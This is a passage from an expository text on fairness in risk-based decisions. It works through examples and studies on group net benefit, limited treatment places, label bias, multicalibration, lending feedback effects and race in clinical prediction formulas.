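| Extra harm of a miss | 60 | 45 |
| Extra harm of a false alarm | 4 | 3 |
| Threshold | 6.25% | 6.25% |

A miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm in both groups, but treatment helps ill people more in group 1 than in group 2. A prediction model identifies 90% of the ill people in group 1 and 98% in group 2, and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people in each group. The alternative to using the model is to treat everyone.

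| Policy | Net benefit | Average quality of life, group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.4667 | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 |
| Use the model for everyone | 0.4693 | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 |
| Treat all of group 1, use the model in group 2 | 0.4780 | 95.00 | 89.02 | 92.01 |

Wang and colleagues compare using a model to decide whom to treat with treating everyone. The model has the higher net benefit, but treating everyone gives the higher average quality of life. Measured in true positives, the model's gain in group 2 is larger than its loss in group 1. But each true positive is worth 60 points in group 1 and only 45 in group 2, so the loss is slightly larger when measured in quality of life.

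The difference is only a hundredth of a point, so the example proves that a reversal can happen but not that it would matter much. The last row of the table, added to their example, shows a bigger improvement when each group gets the policy that suits it. The model also seems miscalibrated in group 1. Of the 54,000 people it leaves untreated there, 5,000 (9%) are ill. That rate is above the threshold, so a calibrated model would have flagged some of them.

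Different stakes between two groups can reverse the overall result only when the model has a higher net benefit than the alternative in one group and a lower one in the other. One can then calculate how large the difference in stakes would have to be. Wang and colleagues do this for SCORE2, a European tool that predicts a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event. They compare using it at a 3% threshold with giving everyone cholesterol-lowering drugs. SCORE2 has the higher net benefit in women and overall, but the lower one in men. The overall result would be misleading if preventing a miss were worth more than 2.16 times as much in men as in women. Trial evidence suggests that the drugs reduce risk by 28% in men and 15% in women, a ratio of 1.87, so SCORE2 still has the higher net benefit overall. If the reduction in women were 12%, treating everyone would have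 the higher net benefit. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% threshold to illustrate the method and do not offer the result as medical advice.

### Measuring each group's position

Net benefit also leaves out the harm that disease causes before any treatment. If nobody receives treatment, net benefit is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease suffers more. This omission matters for judging whether a model narrows an existing inequality between groups. It doesn't affect the choice between models for one group, because that harm is the same whichever model the doctor uses.

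Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put that harm back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *b* + *λ* × net benefit.

Here *b* is the group's base rate, and *λ* is the share of the disease's harm that treatment removes in a true positive. A group scores 1 if no member has the disease, and 0 if every member has it and none is treated.

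They tested the measure on people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British research database. One model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so doctors could refer people with a risk of at least 15% to a diet and exercise programme. They set *λ* at 0.58 because a trial had found that such a programme cut new cases by 58%. The table gives the scores per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity.

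| Ethnic group | No programme | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and groups in which diabetes was most common gained most. The gap between white and Asian people fell by 48, from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people, which lowered their score by 32 points and removed more than half of their benefit. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by harming both groups, so a narrower gap alone does not show an improvement.

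These estimates come from 477,558 people, but only 2.1% of them were Asian and 1.6% Black, so the figures for those groups are less certain. The score's unit is the harm of having the disease untreated, and Wang and colleagues point out that totals can mislead if that harm differs between groups.

The other model predicted the risk of lung cancer within six years, to decide who should have a CT scan. The threshold was 1.5%, as in British and American screening programmes, and *λ* was 0.20. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues divided people into fifths by the deprivation of the area where they lived. Without screening, the least deprived fifth scored 9,975 and the most deprived 9,933. Screening added 5.0 points in the most deprived fifth, 2.1 in the second most deprived and less in the others.

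In both cases, helping the population as a whole did not conflict with helping the worst-off group. Doctors could use the best threshold for each group, since treating one person did not prevent them from treating another.

### When there are too few places

The conflict appears when there are not enough places for everyone who would benefit. Giving a place to one person then means refusing it to someone else, and that lost opportunity is a further cost of acting. Let *m* be the cost of using up a place, measured in false positives. Acting on a case with probability *p* now costs (1 − *p*) + *m* on average, and leaving it alone costs *cp*, so the decision maker should act when

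*p* ≥ (1 + *m*)/(1 + *c*).

The cost *m* rises until the number of people above the threshold equals the number of places. If errors have the same costs in every group, the new threshold is also the same for every group.

In the chemotherapy example, the doctor would like to treat 28 patients. With only 16 places, the doctor should treat the ten women and six men in the 50% category. The best use of a seventeenth place would be a patient at 25%, for whom treatment prevents an expected cost of 1 and causes one of 0.75. An extra place is therefore worth 0.25, which is the value of *m*, and the threshold is 1.25/5, or 25%. (The patients at 25% are exactly at the threshold, so treating or refusing one makes no difference once *m* is included.)

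The doctor now misses four of the nine cancers in women and four of the seven in men. To lower the men's rate, the doctor would have to take places from women. Each place that goes to a man at 25% instead of a woman at 50% adds 1.25 to the total cost. Unlike levelling down, this helps men as a group, so people who care about distribution have to choose between a lower total cost and a lower miss rate for men.

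When places are limited, the threshold also depends on the size of the harms. If *F* is the extra harm of a false alarm, *M* is the extra harm of a miss, and *m* is measured in the same units, the threshold becomes (*F* + *m*)/(*F* + *M*). In the quality-of-life example, both groups had a threshold of 6.25%. If *m* is 16 points per place, the threshold rises to 31% in group 1, where *F* is 4 and *M* is 60, and to 40% in group 2, where *F* is 3 and *M* is 45. Equal ratios of *F* to *M* therefore guarantee equal thresholds only when there are places for everyone above the threshold.

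Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured the trade-off for lung screening. Their model flagged 4.8% of people at the usual threshold, so they capped the share flagged at 3% or 1% and tried separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else. They compared the pair of thresholds that was best for the whole population with the pair that was best for the most deprived fifth.

| Effect of favouring the most deprived fifth, per 10,000 people | 3% cap | 1% cap |
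|---|---|---|
| Gain in the most deprived fifth | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Loss in the population as a whole | 0.8 | 0.7 |

They describe the overall differences as very small, which is true in absolute terms, but the benefit of screening is also very small. If the fifths are equal in size, screening without a cap adds between 1.4 and 2.7 points per 10,000 people overall, so a loss of 0.8 points is at least 30% of that gain.

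Whether the lower average is acceptable depends on how much extra weight the most deprived should have. Under the 3% cap, their gain adds 0.84 to the population average, but everyone else's losses subtract 1.64, so the average falls by 0.8. A prioritarian would accept this if they think a benefit to the most deprived fifth counts at least twice as much as the same benefit to anyone else. Under the 1% cap, it would have to count 2.25 times as much. A rule between the two extremes might offer a better trade-off, and so might funding more scans, which would reduce the need to choose.

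Limited capacity can override a cutoff chosen by weighing errors and group differences. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) used data on income, reoffending and diabetes to choose a single cutoff for all groups, weighting the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the gap between groups. If that cutoff would have flagged more people than there were places, they raised it until the number fit. With room for 25% of people, capacity set the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. The share was 98.7% with room for 10% and 42.1% with room for 40%.

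These figures depend heavily on the weights that Singh and colleagues chose. A 25% cap set the threshold in only 32.2% of configurations when missed cases had a weight of 0.5, but in all of them when the weight was 3. In the comparison they report in detail, the cutoff without a cap would have flagged about 99% of people, so almost any limit would have taken effect. The experiment does not establish how often capacity decides the threshold in real hospitals or courts.

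When a single cutoff applies to everyone and there are too few places, the places go to the people with the highest scores. Giving more weight to equality between groups then changes nothing unless it pushes the cutoff above the level that capacity requires. The lung screening study allowed thresholds to differ between groups, so the choice of thresholds could still affect who received the scarce scans.

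### Places that cost different amounts

Sometimes helping one group costs more than helping another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a scheme of free rides to court, like the one in their survey. Their fictional city has 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents with court dates. A ride costs $5 for each mile between home and the courthouse, and the budget is $10,000. As in Boston, Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. Everyone who gets a ride appears in court, and everyone else has a known probability of appearing.

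To get the most people to court, the city should rank residents by how much a ride raises their chance of appearing per dollar spent. A ride from four miles away costs $20 and a ride from two miles away costs $10, so the person who lives farther away must be twice as likely to miss court for their ride to be an equally good use of the money. Because the threshold rises with distance, it is stricter on average for Black residents, who tend to live farther away, even though missing court is equally bad for everyone.

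This policy produces 730 extra appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. If the city instead gives them half the rides and spends the same budget as effectively as it can, it gets 710 extra appearances, which is 20 fewer, or just under 3%. That loss is small, but it means 20 more people miss court and risk arrest, and its size depends on the invented distances and probabilities.

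Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report a poll in which 144 Americans faced a similar choice and only 19% picked the option that kept the most people out of jail.

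## Biased labels, uncalibrated scores and later effects

A threshold based on costs works as intended only if the recorded outcomes are right, the scores match real probabilities in each group, and the decisions do not change the population. When one of these assumptions fails, the implied threshold moves away from the right one, *t* = 1/(1 + *c*). Deciding a case with probability *p* the wrong way then adds an expected cost, measured in false positives, of

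(1 + *c*) × |*p* − *t*|.

If a missed case does four times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention, the right threshold is a 20% risk. Leaving someone with a 25% risk untreated then adds an expected harm of 5 × 0.05, or a quarter of the harm of an unnecessary intervention. If a group's threshold is 5 points too high and 100 of its members are spread evenly between the right threshold and the one used, the total added harm equals 12.5 unnecessary interventions. If the threshold is 10 points too high and members are spread at the same density, 200 people are affected and the total is 50. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the harm, so small errors do comparatively little.

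### Records that miss cases

Suppose officials record every positive case in one group but only four in five in another, regardless of the person's risk. A model trained on these records will give someone in the second group with a true risk of 25% a score of 20%. If the decision maker acts at a score of 20% in both groups, the threshold in true risk is 20% for the first group and 25% for the second. The decision maker is then weighting a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm in the first group but only three times as heavily in the second.

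If a share *u* of positive cases goes unrecorded, the decision maker behaves as if the cost ratio were (1 − *u*)(1 + *c*) − 1. The effect is small in absolute terms when the threshold is low. If a fifth of positive cases went unrecorded, a 1.5% threshold for diabetes screening would really be 1.9%. A spam filter with a 91% threshold would flag nothing, because even a post that is certain to be spam would score only 80%.

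Checking the scores against the same records would not reveal the problem, because the scores match those records perfectly. If a fifth of cases were missing from the records in both groups, the thresholds would be equal but too high.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this fault label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their main example is using arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest data can understate the risk of white defendants.

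The bias in arrest data varies by offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that American police are substantially more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people for drug crimes than white people who commit the same crimes. For violent offences, the racial mix of people arrested is consistent with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. One study found that white offenders were somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. A court can therefore reduce the bias by predicting only arrests for violent offences, but many risk tools count an arrest for any new offence, including drug offences.

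A biased record does less harm as an input than as the outcome a model predicts. If police arrest black drug sellers more readily, a black defendant with three past arrests may have sold drugs no more often than a white defendant with one. As long as the outcome is accurate, a model that is given each defendant's race can learn to give black defendants' arrests less weight.

Predicting the wrong outcome can cause similar harm even when the records are accurate. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care. As Bakalar and colleagues recount, black patients tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same level of need, so the algorithm perpetuated bias against them. Suppose a care programme admits patients with predicted costs of at least $10,000, and black patients cost a fifth less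 than equally ill white patients. To be admitted, a black patient would have to be as ill as a white patient who costs $12,500.

After the study, the healthcare provider began re-evaluating its prediction practices. Bakalar and colleagues observe that the solution was better machine learning, so the usual conflict between fairness and efficiency did not arise.

They also note that researchers rarely measure label bias. Many proposed corrections assume that the true base rates are known, or depend on a causal model that nobody can verify. Bakalar and colleagues check reviewers against an expert-labeled sample, which requires neither. If experts found 100 positive cases in the under-recorded group and the records contained 80 of them, the decision maker could lower that group's cutoff from 20% to 16%. With a sample of that size, the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the right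 cutoff would be between about 14% and 18%. This method works for bullying posts, which an expert can read, but not for crimes that nobody reported.

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. A court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released. ProPublica partly dealt with this by following each defendant for their first two years out of jail, though time in jail may have made some of them more likely to offend.

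Decisions can also affect which cases enter the records. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and police record 60% of crimes where they patrol and 30% elsewhere. If police start by patrolling the first district, the records will show 60 crimes there and 30 in the second, and police who follow a model trained on these records will keep patrolling the first.

### Parity on the same records

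Error rates depend on the same labels as risk scores, so biased labels can distort both. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that biased labels are a reason to equalise error rates instead of relying on risk scores. The table shows what the platform in the bullying example would measure for group A, with a cutoff of 0.5, if the labels missed 80 of the group's 400 bullying posts.

| Group A, same decisions | Accurate labels | The labels miss a random fifth of bullying posts | The labels miss 80 posts that the system also misses |
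|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 25% (100 of 400) | 25% (80 of 320) | 6% (20 of 320) |
| False positive rate | 17% (100 of 600) | 24% (160 of 680) | 15% (100 of 680) |
| Precision | 75% | 60% | 75% |

If the labels miss bullying posts at random, the measured false negative rate is still correct, and a platform that equalised it would be unaffected. The measured false positive rate would be too high, because the platform would count 60 correct removals as mistakes. The pattern in the third column seems more likely, since a model trained on the labels will also leave up the veiled insults that labellers fail to recognise. The measured false negative rate is then misleadingly low, and a platform trying to equalise it might raise group A's cutoff and miss even more bullying.

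Biased labels affect demographic parity less, because checking it requires no outcome labels, but the threshold shift it produces may not match the error in the records. When an expert sample is available, correcting the threshold directly is better than imposing demographic parity or equal error rates. When there is no way to estimate the size of the bias, neither a cost calculation nor equal error rates can guarantee equal treatment, and the best option may be to predict something else.

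### Calibration in many groups at once

With accurate labels, scores can still mean different things in different groups, so that one cutoff produces two implied thresholds. A separate calibration curve for each group fixes this when there are few groups, but people belong to several at once. Suppose 400 patients have a score of 20%:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 25 of 100 ill | 15 of 100 ill | 40 of 200 |
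| 60 and over | 15 of 100 ill | 25 of 100 ill | 40 of 200 |
| All ages | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The score is calibrated for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but miscalibrated for all four combinations of sex and age. A 20% cutoff therefore implies a cost ratio of missed cases to false alarms of 3 for younger women and 5.7 for older women.

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Tax and colleagues use a definition that applies to every combination of group and score range. For each combination, the difference between outcome and score must average close to zero over the whole population, with everyone outside that group and range counted as zero. Their method, MCGrad, looks for groups that break this rule.

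One way to measure calibration within a group is to sort its cases by score, find the range of scores where outcomes and scores differ most in total, and divide that difference by the number of cases in the group. The result is the size of the error. Dividing the error by the variation expected from chance alone gives the strength of the evidence. If every score in a group is around 20% and the true rate is 25%, the error is 0.05 whatever the group's size. With 10,000 cases, that error is 12.5 times the chance variation, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. With 100 cases, it is only 1.25 times, less than the average of about 1.6 for a perfectly calibrated model. A system can therefore pass a statistical test in a small group even when its scores for that group are badly calibrated.

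Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, including ones on income, credit and mortgages. Their main measure was the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group. MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, a common method that fits a single rising curve to everyone. When they allowed only one round of correction instead of repeating it, the measure more than doubled on 6 of the 11 datasets. On a short list of groups that researchers had defined in advance, MCGrad achieved an average reduction of 54% using only the underlying features, while a rival method that received the list achieved 51%. Not needing such a list is useful because many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups they should protect.

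MCGrad's results in Meta's live systems are good for most models but not all. On one internal platform, the median model's overall calibration error fell by 54% in a first trial of 120 models and by 58% in a second trial of 65. But in the worst tenth of models, it rose by at least 8% in the first trial and 26% in the second. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad results and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as testing a model on a different population from the one it was trained on. They warn that a real change in the population could also make MCGrad's corrections harmful.

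Such changes often affect risk tools. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers built from data on 452 Ohio defendants and which courts across the United States now use. Even a tool built from local data can go out of date if a court adopts it as part of a bail reform that changes which defendants come before a judge.

Calibration also does not guarantee that a score uses all the available information. Suppose half the applicants in a poor neighbourhood have a 4% risk of default and half have a 20% risk. A bank that looks only at the postcode gives them all a score of 12%, which is correct on average. If it refuses anyone above 10%, it refuses everyone in the neighbourhood, including the applicants with a 4% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A multicalibration check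 that included income could expose the problem if income separated the low-risk applicants from the high-risk ones.

Broad risk categories can hide unequal standards. Suppose "high risk" starts at a 30% chance of reoffending in one group and 40% in another, but half of the people in the category reoffend in each group. The category looks calibrated, but a court that detains everyone in it applies a lower risk threshold to the first group.

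These failures make a common score cutoff unreliable, but they do not undermine the case for a common implied threshold. Recalibrating the scores, rather than equalising error rates, restores the common implied threshold.

### Thresholds for small groups

Correcting scores group by group is unreliable when a group has few cases. Suppose 40 members of a group score close to the cutoff and 8 of them are positive. The best estimate of the implied threshold is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%, which corresponds to cost ratios from 8.5 to 1.9. With 800 positives among 4,000 people, the interval would be 19% to 21%. For the small group, next year's data may lead to a very different cutoff.

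Cooper and colleagues measured how much individual predictions depend on which data happen to be in the training sample. They trained 101 random forest models on different resamples of the COMPAS data. For about half the people in the test set, two models picked at random agreed on the prediction less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, they agreed only about half the time.

As a remedy, they let the models vote and gave no prediction when agreement was below 75%. On a census dataset used to predict income, a typical single model had an error rate of 17%. With voting, the error rate was 8% on the cases the vote decided and close to 40% on those it left undecided. Somebody still has to decide the remaining cases, many of which are probably near the threshold, where a fair standard matters most.

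Cooper and colleagues also found that group error rates varied widely between models, and that after voting most of the standard datasets showed little difference between groups. They conclude that many published findings of unfairness are unreliable. This is a serious problem for parity rules, which adjust thresholds in response to measured gaps. If the system misses 10 of a group's 40 positive cases, the false negative rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval is 14% to 40%. Adjusting the threshold to match another group's rate could correct a difference that does not exist.

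Pooling makes the estimates steadier. A common form averages the group's rate with the overall rate, giving the group's rate more weight as its cases accumulate. For instance, the analyst could add 60 imaginary cases at the overall rate to each group's data. If the overall rate is 20% and a group of 40 has a rate of 30%, the estimate is (40 × 30% + 60 × 20%)/100, or 24%. For a group of 4,000 with the same 30% rate, it is 29.9%. The analyst can choose the number of imaginary cases by testing which number works best on held-out data.

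MCGrad does something similar by default. Each branch of its decision trees must contain at least 160 training cases, so it can correct a smaller group's scores only together with those of similar people.

Pooling pulls a small group towards the majority's pattern even when the group really is different. A wide confidence interval is not evidence that a common cutoff is safe. Labelling more of the small group's cases, especially those near the cutoff, is a better remedy.

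### When loans change the borrowers

Even accurate labels and calibrated scores describe people as they were before the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models whether a lending rule raises or lowers a group's average credit score. In the model, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls by a larger amount after default, while a refused applicant's score stays the same.

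If repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150, a loan raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying. A bank that needs four repaid loans to cover one default breaks even at 80%. Applicants between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit on average from loans that the bank expects to lose money on. Below 67%, a loan lowers the applicant's expected score, and the bank still expects to lose money.

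Liu and colleagues assume that the bank is always the more cautious party, as it is here. They prove that a bank maximising its profit then never lowers a group's average score. A parity rule can. Take an invented group in which 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 50% chance:

| Share of the group receiving loans | Change in the group's average score |
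|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3.0 |
| 100% | −10.5 |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to the top 20%. Lending to 40% would be best for the group, and lending to much more than 70% would leave it worse off than no loans. Liu and colleagues call this relationship between the share of the group that gets loans and the effect on the group the outcome curve.

Now add a second, better-off group, in which 80% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. What a parity rule does to the first group depends on how large the second one is:

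| Size of the better-off group, relative to the first | First group under equal lending rates | First group under equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40% get loans, +12.0 | 40% get loans, +12.0 |
| 3.5 times | 80% get loans, −3.0 | 40% get loans, +12.0 |
| 5 times | 80% get loans, −3.0 | 85% get loans, −4.8 |

When the better-off group is large, refusing its good customers costs the bank a lot, so the bank meets the constraint by lending to people in the small group who will probably default. When the groups are closer in size, it refuses some good customers instead. If the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate and the better-off group is twice the size of the other, lending in the better-off group falls from 80% to 40% and that group's average gain from 42 points to 21.

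Liu and colleagues prove that either parity rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better. Requiring equal true positive rates can cause the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

One of their results is that a parity rule helps in more situations when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay and so lends it too little. Suppose the bank gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying, but 85% of them actually repay. A parity rule that led the bank to lend to them would raise the group's average score by 18.75 points and increase the bank's profit. This kind of bias therefore strengthens the case for parity in lending, although correcting the scores would achieve the same result without the risk of lending too much.

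Another option, which Liu and colleagues suggest, is to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the bank's lost profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, but it avoids loans that would probably hurt the borrower.

Their analysis covers a single round of decisions. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds using 301,526 credit scores. Equal true positive rates eventually led both groups to good outcomes. Equal lending rates did too, but only after temporarily harming the advantaged group. A rule that looks harmful after one round may therefore work in the long run, at least in a model that leaves out recessions and other outside changes.

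### When a fairer rule also pays the lender

Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a lender would later have done better with a fairer rule. They give fairness a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 counts only the lender's losses, and find the best rule for each weight on the existing data. They then let the loans change applicants' scores and apply each rule again to the population it produced. A weight is a bad choice if, in this second round, a higher one improves either the lender's losses or the fairness measure without worsening the other.

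Giving fairness no weight can be a bad choice because a loan at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average but may have valuable later effects. Suppose the lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%. An applicant at that point who repays might rise to a 90% chance, and a second loan would then earn 0.4 on average. An applicant who defaults gets no second loan and causes no further loss. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth 0.83 × 0.4, or 0.33, in the next round, compared with nothing for refusing. Applicants slightly below break-even bring almost the same later gain for a very small immediate loss.

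Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every fairness weight below some positive level is a bad choice under two main conditions. The first is that the fairness measure is the refusal rate of the worse-off group. The second is that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after a refusal. If the measure is instead the gap between the groups' refusal rates, the lender may narrow it by refusing more of the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the lender gains more on one group than it loses on the other and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

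They tested this with American credit scores from a 2007 report by the Federal Reserve, simulating 500,000 applicants, of whom 88% were white and 12% black. A default cost a borrower 150 points and a refusal cost an applicant 50. They varied the reward for repaying:

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were bad choices | Score cutoff for black applicants at the lowest weight that was not |
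|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants did not change. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between groups and set the reward at 75 points, the rule raised the cutoff for white applicants, which reached 700 at a fairness weight of about 0.4. The loss on the white majority outweighed the gain on black applicants, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

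Their fairness measure counts only refusals. It treats an applicant who borrows, defaults and cannot borrow again as no worse off than one who was refused twice, even though the first now has a debt and a lower score. A separate check is therefore needed to see whether the extra loans help borrowers. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score, a loan raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above 67%. The lender breaks even at 83%, so extra borrowers between 67% and 83% would be expected to gain. If repayment adds only 37.5 points, that range shrinks to between 80% and 83%.

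A lender can even benefit because its applicants become less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues ran a version in which repaying did not raise an applicant's score and a default still lowered it by 150 points. They measured the lender's loss by its error rate, which counts both defaults and refusals of people who would have repaid. As the fairness weight rose from zero, black applicants became less likely to repay, but the lender's error rate fell.

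This happens because people who are unlikely to repay are easy to classify. When applicants have a 50% chance of repaying, the lender is wrong half the time whatever it decides. If half of them default and their chance falls to 20%, the lender can refuse them next time and be wrong about only 20% of them. With the other half still at 50%, the lender's average error drops from 50% to 35%. When Valdrighi and colleagues counted only profits and losses on actual loans, the lender's result never improved.

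Equal false negative rates can mislead in a similar way. The false negative rate is based on the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. If being refused damages people's prospects more than defaulting does, some of these applicants stop being creditworthy and are no longer counted, so the rate falls even though they are worse off.

Later effects should be included in the cost matrix, but they do not by themselves favour parity. In the example with a second loan, repayment of the first loan is worth 1.4 to the lender instead of 1, which lowers the break-even repayment probability from 83% to 78%. If repaying improves later prospects more in one group than in another, the cost ratios differ and so should the thresholds. To measure this difference, a lender would have to follow its borrowers over several loans, and it would still see repayments only from people it had accepted.

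## Whether a decision may depend on group membership

To calibrate scores within each group, or to give groups different cost ratios, a decision maker needs to know who belongs to which group. Discrimination law often restricts the use of that information, and the restrictions depend on what the information is for. It has three main uses:

- To check a system. A platform compares the share of bullying among each group's posts at the cutoff. The result may lead it to change the system, but no decision about a post depends on the author's group.
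- To estimate risk. A court's model takes account of sex because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A man and a woman with the same record get different scores, but the court detains both sexes at the same probability.
- To set the threshold. A doctor gives chemotherapy to women with at least a 14% risk of cancer and to men with at least a 20% risk. A man and a woman who both have a 17% risk get different decisions.

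Using group membership only to check how a decision rule performs mainly raises questions of privacy, because nobody's treatment depends on their own group. Using it to estimate risk means judging people partly by how others in their group have fared. Age and postcode are used in the same way, but race and sex have a long history as grounds for exclusion. Setting different thresholds for different groups needs further justification, because people with the same estimated risk can then be treated differently.

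### Diabetes risk without race

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who calculated the effects of equal error rates in diabetes screening, also tested a model that estimated risk from age and body mass index alone, without race or ethnicity. Under this model, a 30-year-old Asian patient with an index of 21.5 has an estimated risk of 1.15%, below the screening threshold of 1.5%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. A 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 has an estimated risk of 1.9%, but the true figure for such patients is 1.3%. The first patient would therefore miss a worthwhile test, and the second would get an unnecessary one. Nearly 14% of all Asian patients would miss a screening expected to help them, and about 9% of all White patients would get one expected to leave them worse off.

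*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used the same survey data to test whether more information about each patient could correct the scores without adding race. It added waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and several other facts, and the race-blind scores were still miscalibrated.

They also estimated the loss in dollars, assuming that a screening costs $100, including time off work, and that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times as much.

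| Patients | Same decision with or without race | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

Leaving out race loses about $1.50 per patient, averaged across all patients. Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that race doesn't change the decision. For those whose decision does change, risk is close to the threshold, so the value of screening is close to its cost. Averaged over only the 16% of Asian patients who are affected, the loss is about $49 each, or half the cost of a screening.

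*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for three other diseases. In the last two columns, one unit is the benefit of intervening for one person who has the disease.

| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Added by using race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
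| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000. The diabetes gains are about 2 per 10,000 overall and 11 per 10,000 for Asian patients. The 2025 figures assume that the models that include race are accurate. The race-blind versions are averages of those models' predictions, and a model trained from scratch without race might do better or worse.

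The losses are larger when there are too few treatment places, because the threshold is then well above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to a benefit of 533 for Black patients.

Coots and colleagues conclude that the gains may not justify using race if doing so causes other harms, such as lower trust in doctors. Those harms would not have to be large to outweigh the gains. On their assumptions, someone with a 5% risk of diabetes gains $250 from being screened, after subtracting the cost. If a typical Asian patient had that risk, and questions about race deterred one patient in thirty from being screened, the loss would cancel the gain from using race.

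### The case against race in medical formulas

In the diabetes data, using race gets more care to minority patients. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists formulas in which it may do the opposite. A risk score for heart failure adds three points for any patient who is not black, so black patients are rated as lower risk and may get less care. Its designers gave no reason for this. Vyas and colleagues argue that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic differences, and that it can stand in for circumstances doctors could record directly. The study behind a formula for predicting vaginal birth after a caesarean found that marital status and type of insurance also predicted success, but the formula included race and left those out.

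The best-known example of a race-adjusted score is a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. One version multiplied the result by 1.21 for black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. If a clinic refers patients to a specialist when the estimate falls to 20, a black patient's unadjusted figure has to fall to 16.5. Adjusting the score therefore has the same effect as setting a separate cutoff, and it applies the same standard to both groups only if the adjustment is accurate. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* describes the adjustment as an error that could delay referrals and transplants. A national task force has since led a revision that removed race from the formula.

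In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski defends using race to predict patients' risk. He argues that a predictor only has to improve the prediction, so doctors don't need to know why risk differs by race. He accepts that many patients fear the misuse of racial data, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let that stop efforts to improve predictions. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes a concern like Manski's among people who build and use these models, that leaving race out could harm every group, and minority patients most. Manski's argument is strong when the recorded outcomes are right, but if doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model that includes race will reproduce that error more precisely.

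American heart guidelines dropped race from their risk equations in March 2026, when they adopted a new set called PREVENT. The physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the change in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) and suggests that removing race made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also uses newer data from 6 million patients and adds kidney health and zip code, so its performance doesn't show the effect of removing race alone.

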